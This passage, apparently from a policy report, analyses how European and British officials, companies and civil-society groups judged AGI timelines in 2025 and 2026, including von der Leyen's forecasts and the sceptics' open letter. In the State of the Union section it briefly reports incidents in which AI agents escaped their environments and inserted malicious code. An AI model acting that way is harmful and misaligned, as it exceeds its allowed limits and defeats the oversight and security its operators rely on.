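Twelve days before the hearing, Byrne's own committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had made a more detailed case for new laws. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its members, who came from three parties, concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than "our ability to manage the risks". They said British regulation lacked, among other things, statutory powers to examine models, controls on how companies train and use models internally, and a power to stop. Internal controls are especially relevant to self-improvement, which would happen inside a company, possibly months before it released anything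 a regulator could test.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, argues for an international ban on superintelligence. By December 2025 it had gathered support from more than 100 British parliamentarians for a milder statement, which said that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. The signatories did not have to agree on when superintelligence would arrive.

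A ban is easiest to justify if nobody can tell how close the danger is. AISI's directors fear that clear evidence of runaway progress will come only when it has begun. If so, a rule that takes effect at some visible threshold may come too late, and the safe course is to prohibit the attempt beforehand. But if Ranger is right and AGI is at least 14 years off, an early ban might hold back useful research for years to prevent something that no company could yet do. The forbidden activity would also be hard to define, because AI already does a quarter of one leading company's research, and no obvious line separates that from the work a treaty would have to outlaw.

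Ministers have neither accepted a ban nor ruled one out. When Berger asked for regulation in February, Leong promised to legislate "where necessary", but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". AISI wrote in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

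Taken literally, Burnham's demand that humans always retain control would forbid recursive self-improvement, at least when no person could intervene. Burnham did not draw that conclusion before the committee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific than the prime minister. White told Byrne that Amodei wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement so that people stay involved in AI development. Burnham also reported hearing from people in the laboratories that governments needed to intervene.

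The American president, Donald Trump, has been less receptive. ABC News reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Most of the companies that might build AI that improves itself are American, so if Trump declines to sign the Manchester Compact, it will not bind the government with the most power over them.

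## The European Commission's changing expectations

Unlike Burnham, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has said when she expects AI to reach a particular capability. On 20 May 2025 she told a budget conference in Brussels that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and that people had once expected this around 2050. In September 2026 she called for a slowdown in the most advanced models, but did not say when they would become dangerous.

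### A date in a budget speech

The EU fixes most of its spending seven years at a time. Negotiators settled the budget for 2021 to 2027 in 2019 and 2020, and by the spring of 2025 the Commission was preparing its proposal for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, complained that the current budget belonged to a world that no longer existed. That budget committed 90% of its money from the start, and its provisions for moving funds covered less than 4% of the total. On a budget of about €1.2 trillion, 4% is €48 billion, or just under €7 billion a year for unforeseen needs.

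Von der Leyen's first example of an unforeseen development was AI. She recalled that during the last budget negotiations people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She concluded that the new budget had to be less rigid, because nobody could tell in 2025 where innovation would lead by the end of the budget period.

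Von der Leyen's remark is a forecast, but she used it mainly to show how quickly expectations can go out of date, so the size of the revision matters more than the new date. In about five years, the expected wait shrank from three decades to between seven and nineteen months. If people could be so wrong in 2020, they could be wrong again in 2025, which is also a reason to doubt the 2026 date.

The rest of the speech suggests that von der Leyen was not planning around that year. She promised a central place for farm subsidies and for cohesion policy, which supports poorer regions. She listed AI with space, biotechnology, clean technology and defence among the sectors that a new European Competitiveness Fund would finance. She did not ask what machines that reason about as well as people would mean for the jobs that regional funds are supposed to create, as she presumably would have if she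 had firmly expected such machines before the new budget began.

### What "human reasoning" could mean

Von der Leyen didn't say how close AI would have to get to human reasoning to "approach" it, or whose reasoning she meant. She may have meant that AI would do about as well as people on tests of logic and mathematics. That forecast had nearly come true when she made it, because AI companies were already selling models that work through a problem in steps before answering. She may instead have been predicting something close to AGI, which is a much bolder claim because most mental work also requires people to remember what happened last month, learn on the job and cope with unfamiliar situations.

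The 2050 date fits the strong reading better, because it lies well within the range that British officials found in older surveys about human-level AI. "Next year" is easier to defend on the weak reading. Von der Leyen gave no source for either date, but if 2050 came from surveys of that kind and "next year" from progress in reasoning models, part of the 24-year difference comes from comparing two different events. The rest is probably a real change in expectations.

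It is also unclear whether "we" means the Commission, its advisers or informed people in general. The Commission published the speech, so the forecast carries its president's authority, but that does not make it a position that all the commissioners have adopted. Scientists later challenged the claim in a letter, and the Commission replied. Von der Leyen gave neither a probability nor a definition, so even in December 2026 it is hard to say whether she was right.

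### The case for a flexible budget

Von der Leyen's broader argument is much stronger than the date she gave. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which she called "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The last payments under that budget would fall more than nine years after her speech in Brussels. The same length of time before the speech, in autumn 2015, Google researchers were still well over a year from publishing the transformer. Officials trying then to decide what Europe should spend on AI in 2025 would have had almost no basis for the decision.

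The current budget had a similar problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost two years into the seven-year period, when most of the money was already allocated. The EU can't budget for only a year or two at a time, because its treaties require each budget framework to cover at least five years and all member states to agree to it. A period somewhat shorter than seven years is possible, and Bonini (2025), in *Von der Leyen calls for EU budget based on NRRP model*, reported on the day of the speech that the new framework might not last until 2034. If the period isn't shortened, the EU has to leave more of the money unallocated.

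An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the EU can spend €10 billion on one of two programmes. One suits a future in which AI replaces office workers, the other a future in which it mostly assists them. The right programme produces €15 billion in benefits and the wrong one €5 billion. If officials choose in 2027 and think the two futures equally likely, they can expect €10 billion in benefits. If they wait until 2030, when they can see which future has come, they get €15 billion minus the cost of the delay. If the delay costs €2 billion, waiting is better by €3 billion, and choosing early would be better only if officials were more than 80% sure which future was coming.

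Flexibility is most valuable to a government that is unsure what AI will do. If the Commission knew that AI would match human reasoning in 2026, and knew the consequences, it could write a rigid budget to suit. Von der Leyen's case for flexibility required only a reasonable chance that AI would change what Europe has to pay for before the end of 2034, whether or not her own forecast was right, or even probable. Almost all forecasters in 2025 would have accepted that there was such a chance, including many who thought 2026 was far too early for AGI.

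There are still good arguments against a large reserve. Regions and farmers can't plan around money that might go elsewhere, and some of the budget is already committed. Euronews (2025) put the repayment of the EU's pandemic debt at €24 billion a year, or about 8% of the proposed total over seven years. The Commission also manages EU spending, so it gains influence when less of the money has a fixed purpose. Its president therefore has a reason to choose dramatic examples of change. That doesn't refute the case for flexibility, but it is a reason not to treat an illustration in a budget speech as a careful forecast.

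### The next generation of models

The forecast was consistent with the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme to build up European computing power, data, skills and use of AI, which the Commission had published in April 2025, six weeks before the speech. In the plan, the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capability towards AGI, but it named no year. Leading companies were then releasing major new models roughly once a year, so the passage suggests large gains soon, though a leap "towards" AGI could still end well short of it.

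The plan has more formal weight than the speech because the Commission adopted it as an institution. The Commission also wanted to build AI gigafactories, computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so that European companies could train very large models. Forecasting a powerful next generation of models strengthened the case for building these centres in Europe. But a centre of that size takes years to finance, build and connect to the grid, so if the leap came in 2026, European companies would have to respond to it afterwards. The gigafactories therefore suit a timeline of five or ten years better than von der Leyen's timeline of one year.

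The Commission also collects forecasts from the companies. Its AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The risks include loss of human control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These estimates are more precise than "approach human reasoning", and officials can check them against later models. However, they are the companies' own forecasts and concern particular dangers rather than AGI.

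### The call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026 von der Leyen returned to the speed of AI in the Commission president's annual speech to the European Parliament, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026). She began by calling the speed of change "incredible". According to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), she warned that advanced models could enable hacking on an unprecedented level and that self-improving models posed growing dangers. She pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

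Von der Leyen then told the parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", by which she evidently meant recursive self-improvement. She concluded, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." LaCasse quotes both remarks in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*. According to the European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the Commission will bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier". It will also work on model evaluation and early warning with partners, among which von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom.

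The implied timeline is short but vague. Asking companies to slow down in 2026 makes little sense if the danger is 25 years away. But von der Leyen gave no year for self-improvement, and the word "models" could suggest that such systems already existed, though according to the AI Security Institute's account ten weeks later, they did not. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that she also set no date for the meeting and named no companies. The plan therefore doesn't indicate how many months she thought Europe had.

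The more important change since 2025 is that von der Leyen came to treat the timeline as something governments could influence. In the budget speech, she treated AI progress as something Europe had to prepare for but couldn't control, while in the State of the Union address she treated it as something companies and public authorities could delay. That complicates any forecast, because if a model capable of improving itself arrives in 2032 instead of 2028, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the technology was harder than expected or the slowdown worked.

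The Commission may not be able to do much to bring about a slowdown. Stanciuc notes that it already has powers to enforce rules on these models. But the AI Act mainly covers models offered in Europe, so it might not cover a self-improving system that an American company kept for internal use. This may be why von der Leyen proposed a discussion rather than an order. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, praised her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still had no clear red lines and no credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Two members of the European Parliament who had worked on AI legislation, Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, had recently defended the existing law. LaCasse reports that McNamara said the EU had "already legislated for exactly this scenario", while Benifei wanted it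 to enforce the rules fully.

Von der Leyen also drew her argument from the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had introduced the phrase "pace the frontier" in an essay four days before the address. He urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly, to let outside evaluators work in-house, and to seek an exemption from American competition law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea the same day. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, objected that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

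The objection is partly fair. Warnings from the people who run the laboratories are more credible when slowing down would reduce their sales. But a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could also protect their lead, and not all of them wanted one. The day before the address, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that competition already gave laboratories a reason to build safely. The people developing the technology were therefore less clear than von der Leyen suggested. She did name a source this time, so listeners could judge it for themselves.

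### Gaining from other people's models

In the same address von der Leyen said that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. A year earlier she had called a European AI essential to the continent's independence. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform summarized the 2025 address as saying that Europe wanted to be the home of the next wave of frontier technologies, especially in AI. In 2026 she emphasized using AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. The Commission promised initiatives for these sectors in November.

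This strategy works best if AI spreads gradually. Von der Leyen told the parliament that the key was to create "the value that AI has not yet delivered", which assumes that much of the benefit will come from putting AI to work in factories and hospitals. That work takes years, and a country with good industrial data and skilled engineers could do it well with a model from California. The first companies to use a technology often need to adapt their whole business to it, and the inventor has no great advantage in doing that.

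The strategy is riskier if AI starts to improve itself. The leading companies could then pull far ahead, and they or their governments might keep the best systems for themselves. In the British Take-Off scenario, the EU's member states are not among the allies that get early, limited access. Von der Leyen's economic plan therefore fits a longer timeline than the danger she described.

A successful slowdown at the frontier would reconcile the two by giving European companies time to catch up in using AI. The plan could also work despite fast progress if several companies kept selling similar models and Europe could switch between them. The Commission controls neither condition. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe need not win the race to build the largest models, but that expertise at the frontier accumulates and Europe needs enough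 of it to keep any advantage in applied AI.

The Commission is still trying to build its own capacity. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's computing capacity, according to Margarida Silva of the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations. This is a sensible hedge against losing access, and it would be useful on almost any timeline.

### A window of 12 to 18 months

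On 30 November 2026, the Commission's special envoy Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish businessman and former co-head of the German software company SAP, set out a plan for European AI. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to act. Counted from that day, the period ends between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028.

The spring 2028 date is a competitive deadline, not a prediction that AGI will arrive by then. It depends on what Europe's rivals do as well as on what AI can do. The deadline would be just as tight if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because American companies could still sign up Europe's hospitals and manufacturers over the next 18 months, and those customers might then find it expensive to move their data and retrain their staff.

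Conversely, AGI could arrive in early 2028 even if European companies had done everything Snabe wanted. His deadline is harder to test than a capability forecast, which can be checked against what AI can do on the date in question. Testing the deadline would mean finding out whether a Europe that acted in 2029 could still catch up, and that might take a decade. Deadlines of this kind are also easy to extend, because few politicians will announce that it is too late to try.

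The deadline shows that the Commission's envoy thinks AI is already valuable enough for a delay of a year or two to be harmful. It also makes von der Leyen's complaint about rigid budgets more relevant, because the next EU budget starts in January 2028, when at least 13 of Snabe's maximum of 18 months will have passed. Most of the public money for anything Europe does before the deadline will have to come from national governments or from the current EU budget, which negotiators designed in 2019 and 2020.

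## European civil society groups that doubt short timelines

In May 2025, von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, but she gave no source. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group in Dublin, asked the European Commission for one. ICCL's findings led to an open letter, which it published on 10 November 2025, in which 73 scientists urged von der Leyen to withdraw the statement.

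The signatories and their allies distrust the people who predict short timelines and think AGI is a confused idea, and many also think the predicted dates are too early. These objections are independent. Someone who expects AGI by 2030, for example, can still object to a public authority taking its forecasts from executives who are selling AI.

### The request for documents

ICCL filed a freedom of information request for the evidence behind the sentence in the speech. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations. They came from three American chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use to train their models.

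Von der Leyen's date of 2026 may have come from Amodei. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a critical study of the industry's promises, notes that in October 2024 Amodei said AGI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. If his statement was one of the Commission's sources, von der Leyen repeated the date but left out that it could be much later.

The signatories called the Commission President's statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), which quotes the letter at length. They wrote that she was undermining Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating the remarks without independent verification, while baseless hype was already feeding a speculative bubble. RTÉ's *Scientists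 call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they asked her to retract the statement, evaluate the marketing claims of AI products diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence.

The first signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that their fields ranged from computer science and cognitive science to ethics and sociology. A week later the statement had more than 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

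The 200 signatories chose to sign the open letter, so their views don't establish what most scientists thought. But their doubts about 2026 were not unusual. The median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, although that was for a much more demanding milestone than approaching human reasoning.

### The Commission's reply

A Commission spokesperson quoted by RTÉ said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", so plans should not depend on forecasts from five or ten years ago. The spokesperson said responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios rather than guessing the future.

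Much of this is right, since the case for a flexible budget never depended on the 2026 date. The spokesperson also had a point about the wording, because AI that approaches human reasoning does not yet match it, and some of the coverage blurred the difference. MLex, for example, summarised von der Leyen as claiming that AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year".

But the reply makes the speech sound more cautious than it was. Von der Leyen had said "we expect", which is how people introduce a forecast, and she could have made the same point about old forecasts without naming a new year. The spokesperson neither withdrew the sentence nor defended its sources in the remarks RTÉ quotes. Still, the Commission did give up the bolder interpretation, so after November 2025 nobody could fairly cite the speech as an official forecast of human-level AI in 2026.

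Another speech strengthened the signatories' case for better evidence. In November 2025 Science|Business reported that the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, had apparently cited a discredited study when she claimed that AI increased patents. The Commission pointed to a feature in *Nature*, but the feature didn't mention AI's effect on patents and quoted several materials scientists who were sceptical of large technology companies' claims. ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had answered a request for documents with at least one link generated by ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission replied that its staff use AI responsibly and always with human oversight. These episodes suggest that the Commission wasn't checking its statements about AI carefully enough, though they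 have no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

### The financial motive

The letter's main argument is that executives gain when investors and governments believe that AGI is close, and that they rarely offer evidence outsiders can check. It concludes that a public authority shouldn't adopt their predictions as its own.

Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. Venture capitalists encourage founders to overpromise because big promises attract more money.

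Executives' interest in promoting their companies is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false. Executives also see unreleased models and internal research, which is why the British government consults them. Some people without a company to promote are worried too. Combs notes that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, signed a petition in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence.

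The German writer Fersen (2026) makes a sharper reply in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("The confusion of warning with advertising"). Fersen accepts that companies use superintelligence as a sales pitch. In July 2025, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. But Fersen argues that the companies fight warnings about superintelligence, so critics who dismiss those warnings as marketing are adopting the argument of the people who want to build it faster.

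This is true of Zuckerberg, who opposed the call for a slowdown in September 2026, but less true of Amodei, who warns about the technology while selling it. Amodei's warnings could help Anthropic by making its models sound powerful, or harm it by inviting regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger.

The criticism of the Commission holds up whether or not the executives were sincere. Officials should have sought evidence from people with no stake in the answer and said publicly where the date came from, even if AI had gone on to match human reasoning at the start of 2026. Because the criticism doesn't depend on whether the date was right, it can't help estimate when AI will match human reasoning.

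### An undefined goal

Another objection is that von der Leyen's forecast is not a scientific prediction, because nobody could tell whether it had come true. AGI has no agreed test, and "human reasoning" is even vaguer.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades if a particular product disappoints, but deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so almost nothing in the present can refute it and investors can stay excited for much longer. The vagueness also lets companies choose convenient definitions. Belsunces Gonçalves cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass this financial test with a very popular system that was nowhere near human ability.

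Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by describing tasks. Karnofsky used the work in most full-time jobs, and the British scenarios use the length of projects. Such descriptions are hard to test, but economists could at least use data to argue about them.

The objection also applies to the sceptics, who can't say that AGI won't arrive by 2030 if the term is too vague for anyone to say that it will. The signatories called von der Leyen's statement both unscientific and inaccurate, but an untestable claim is hard to prove inaccurate. They could answer that it was wrong on any reasonable definition of AGI, which may well be true, but that answer concedes that reasonable definitions exist.

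Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", like nuclear fusion, which has seemed just out of reach for decades. The paper's own examples don't fit this well. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028, then 17 years away. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. If AGI had still seemed 17 years away, the date would have been 2042. The expected date moved only two years in 14, though two differently worded remarks from one company are weak evidence.

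Belsunces Gonçalves adds that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds, which could test the claim.

The useful part of the objection is that a government giving a date should say what it expects AI to be able to do by then.

### The limits of present methods

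Some sceptics go further and argue that AI companies' current methods are structurally incapable of producing general intelligence. In their view, more data and computing power would not help because the methods lack something essential. Belsunces Gonçalves cites five works published between 2019 and 2025 that make this argument.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland argued in 2020 that computers can't acquire human-like intelligence because they don't grow up in a culture or act in the world. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in 2019 that, for mathematical reasons, machine learning could not be extended to handle human dialogue in its full generality. Three years later, ChatGPT was holding long conversations with millions of people. "Full generality" is a demanding standard, so this doesn't strictly refute them, but it is a reason to be less confident in arguments of this type.

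Saying that AGI is impossible in principle is also different from saying that it needs a new idea. If it is impossible, as Fjelland argues, a forecast of 2050 is as mistaken as one of 2026. If companies only need a breakthrough, the wait is longer by an unknown amount, which could be 18 months or 30 years. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't distinguish between these claims. The paper reports that the feasibility of AGI is controversial and that some researchers think language models already qualify, but later states flatly that AGI is "not technically feasible".

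In *Beyond the AI Hype*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, respond to sceptics, who often point to embarrassing failures such as models that could not count the letter r in "strawberry". They call these failures "valleys" and argue that the "peaks" matter more, because people can choose to use AI only where it is better than they are, as scientists do when they predict the shapes of proteins. The argument works well for transformative AI, which doesn't have to be good at everything, but less well for AGI, since a system with enough valleys doesn't match people at most mental work. The researchers also concede that the valleys could do serious harm if people misuse AI on a large scale.

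British officials share a milder version of the sceptics' doubt, since they accept that the transformer architecture may have fundamental limits. This is a good reason to consider a wide range of dates, but it is not evidence for any particular late date.

### Harms that already exist

Many civil society groups object to short timelines mainly because they distract from existing problems. ICCL's press text, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract*, lists discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental damage as harms that citizens already face. It complains that von der Leyen promoted hype that serves AI companies instead of dealing with these harms. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for fears about imagined threats that draw attention away from urgent ones.

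Shrishak and Birhane try to estimate what the distraction costs. The Commission's generative AI tool, GPT@EC, will cost an estimated €7 million over three years. It runs on cloud contracts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, for which the Commission paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, and the environmental regulator has warned that the country is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions targets.

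The figures show that digital infrastructure is expensive, but they are weak evidence of how much is spent because of belief in AGI. The Commission was paying for cloud services well before ChatGPT, and most of the Irish data centres would presumably be running without any talk of superintelligence, because people also use them for email, shopping and video. The planned expansion is the easiest item on the list to connect with expectations about AI, but a government might want more computing power simply because its companies use more of today's AI.

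Attention to future AI also may not reduce attention to present harms. The EU's AI Act covers both, and officials who learn to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities can use some of the same skills to test it for bias. To show that one displaces the other, the sceptics would need an example of a government dropping a protection because it was preoccupied with AGI.

The nearest candidate is the Commission's proposal to loosen the AI Act. The original law requires a company to register a system in a public EU database if it falls in a category the law treats as risky, even if the company judges that the system is not high-risk. The Commission proposed removing that requirement. In *Safeguard the AI Act*, Amnesty International welcomes the decision of the European Parliament and the member states to restore it, but objects that companies could still leave out information such as their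 reasons for exempting themselves. However, the Commission presented its changes as simplification, and it could want to reduce companies' paperwork without holding any view about AGI.

Still, the harms on ICCL's list are real whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never. A company that rejects job applicants with a biased system is already breaking the law, and a forecast about AGI is not a reason for regulators to delay enforcement.

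### What the sceptics said in 2026

In September 2026, when von der Leyen called for a slowdown in self-improving models, several critics again argued against such fears. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate on AI policy that month. Sinha thinks this has happened about once a year since 2023. One trigger was the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could "kill us all ...". Sinha attributes both this panic and the industry's utopian promises to the same misleading language.

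The science writer Philip Ball blames the companies more directly. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Nine months before the address, O'Sullivan (2025) had similarly argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

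Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two American critics with many readers in Europe, challenged the summer's technical results. *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese version of their article, argues that a widely reported hacking incident was a case of poor security and that AI's mathematical results were less original than they seemed. The Turkish version, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), includes their argument that people who speak of "superintelligence" or of models out of control advertise the products as superhuman and help the companies avoid responsibility for what they have built.

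The point about responsibility is sound, and nothing later in the year weakens it. The point about originality is less secure, because it covers only results published by September 2026, and one important later result could overturn it. Sceptics have a more durable argument that computers can check mathematical proofs, so success in mathematics may not carry over to other work.

None of these writers had moved towards shorter timelines by the autumn. Shrishak and Birhane made their case in November 2025, so their article can't show what they thought of the 2026 results. Von der Leyen had changed her position most clearly, and had come to treat rapid progress as a danger.

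Her choice of authorities changed much less. Ten months after the signatories asked her to find impartial evidence, she again relied on the heads of AI companies, though this time she said so, which answers part of the complaint. But a sceptic who distrusted Amodei and Altman in 2025 had no new reason to trust them in 2026, even if the sceptic would welcome their building more slowly.

### Groups that expect rapid change

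Other European groups think governments are taking short timelines too lightly. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations agrees with ICCL that AI shows signs of a bubble, such as inflated valuations and companies that label products as AI when they contain little of it. It still concludes that transformative effects "could emerge within years rather than decades", and that this makes current policy decisions unusually important.

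The think tank defines transformative impact broadly, as "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". This is less demanding than a new industrial revolution, so its "years" may refer to an earlier and smaller event than the one Karnofsky had in mind. Its data also end in early 2025, before most of the progress that has since persuaded others.

The think tank gives three main reasons for its conclusion: AI is improving faster, cautious companies keep investing in it, and experts have brought their forecasts forward. The sceptics have a good answer to the last two, because if hype drives investment and influences experts, neither the investment nor the forecasts are independent evidence that the hype is justified. The technical progress is better evidence because outsiders can test it. Some of the think tank's other evidence also comes from the industry. An OpenAI employee supplied the figure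 that AI models became 99% cheaper in 18 months, a fall that took solar power around 40 years. Unlike von der Leyen, the think tank says openly that the comparison depends on whether the industry's figures are accurate.

ControlAI, the London group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, puts less weight on timelines, because a ban could make sense even to people who think 2040 more likely than 2028. The Future of Life Institute, which is American but also campaigns in Brussels, asks for a similar ban in the petition that Hinton signed, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and strong public support. ICCL's signatories also asked for scientific evidence, but they wanted it before governments accepted that AGI was near, while the petitioners want it before anyone builds superintelligence.

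The groups that expect rapid change don't agree on what Europe should do about it. In October 2025 Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argued that the Commission's strategy for AI in science was trying to do too many things. The centre's *The RAISE trilemma* lists the three options he saw: help academics get computing power, set up an agency for ambitious innovation, or create a "true frontier AI lab" with its own staff. A European frontier lab would give governments first-hand knowledge of what AI can do, so they would depend less on American executives. That would meet one of ICCL's complaints. But the lab would need large data centres of the kind Shrishak and Birhane oppose, and under ControlAI's ban it would have to stop before reaching superintelligence.

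## France, Germany and other EU member states

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of France and Germany both called for Europe to move faster in AI to keep up with its rivals. Neither call depended on when AGI would arrive. When all 27 EU leaders met in Dublin that November for their first detailed discussion of AI, they wanted more investment and wider use of the technology but postponed decisions on how to fund it. The national governments have mostly set targets and warned about falling behind, so their expectations of AI itself are less clear than those of Britain or von der Leyen.

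### France

The French government appointed a commission of experts on AI in September 2023 and received its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), in March 2024. The experts anticipated neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth, and wrote that AI would not replace people in the coming years. "The coming years" has no clear end, but the forecast suggests that they did not expect companies to be using AGI widely by, say, 2027.

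The French commission estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's annual GDP by 2034, or roughly 9% to 15% of its 2023 GDP. That could double France's growth rate. The gain might be much larger if AI could do most mental work well before 2034. The commission included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level AI. It asked for about €5 billion a year in public money for five years. The government had asked only for advice, so the commission's forecasts did not bind it.

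In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. The organisers had replaced "Safety" in the name with "Action" and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries. The first International AI Safety Report, which summarised the evidence on advanced AI for governments, had come out less than two weeks earlier. It said progress over the following months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

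About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that did not discuss AGI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, mostly from companies and foreign funds, and promised to build data centres as fast as France had restored Notre-Dame cathedral, which took five years.

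Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and predicted that AI would resemble a new country populated by geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The signatories did not take up the prediction, though Amodei was among von der Leyen's sources for her budget speech three months later.

French ministers' statements in 2026 were more urgent. In August Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, told the annual meeting of France's largest employers' federation that whoever gained the upper hand in AI might gain "the upper hand everywhere else", according to The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi. This comes close to describing transformative AI, but without a date. Barrot also warned that whoever controls the most powerful models could cut off a dependent country to coerce or punish it, which he called a "kill switch". The American government had already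 ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, a milder version of what British officials had included in their Take-Off scenario.

Barrot insisted that Europe could still catch up. That would be much harder if the leaders' AI systems were about to begin recursive self-improvement, so he may have expected that to be some way off. But as a minister addressing thousands of business people, he also had good reason to be encouraging.

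Macron made the same case on 3 December, when he called for Europe to speed up to keep pace with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Some of the government's critics argue in the same terms. In September, Atlantico's commentary *L'Intelligence artificielle générale arrive. Et la France regarde ailleurs* (2026) ("AGI is coming. And France is looking elsewhere") warned that France could be left behind as the United States and China accelerated. It treats AGI as the next major technological break, but its complaint is that France is losing a race.

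### Germany

Angela Merkel's government adopted Germany's national AI strategy in November 2018. The strategy distinguished "strong" AI, which would match or exceed people's intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems. The government based its policy on weak AI as a planning assumption. It did not rule out strong AI or say how long it would take.

The assumption that each AI system solves a particular problem was reasonable in 2018, when a system that translated text could not also write software. It is much less useful now that one model can do both and thousands of other tasks. A ministry that plans only for AI that solves particular problems has no obvious point at which to change its plans, because a general system also solves particular problems, and it solves more of them.

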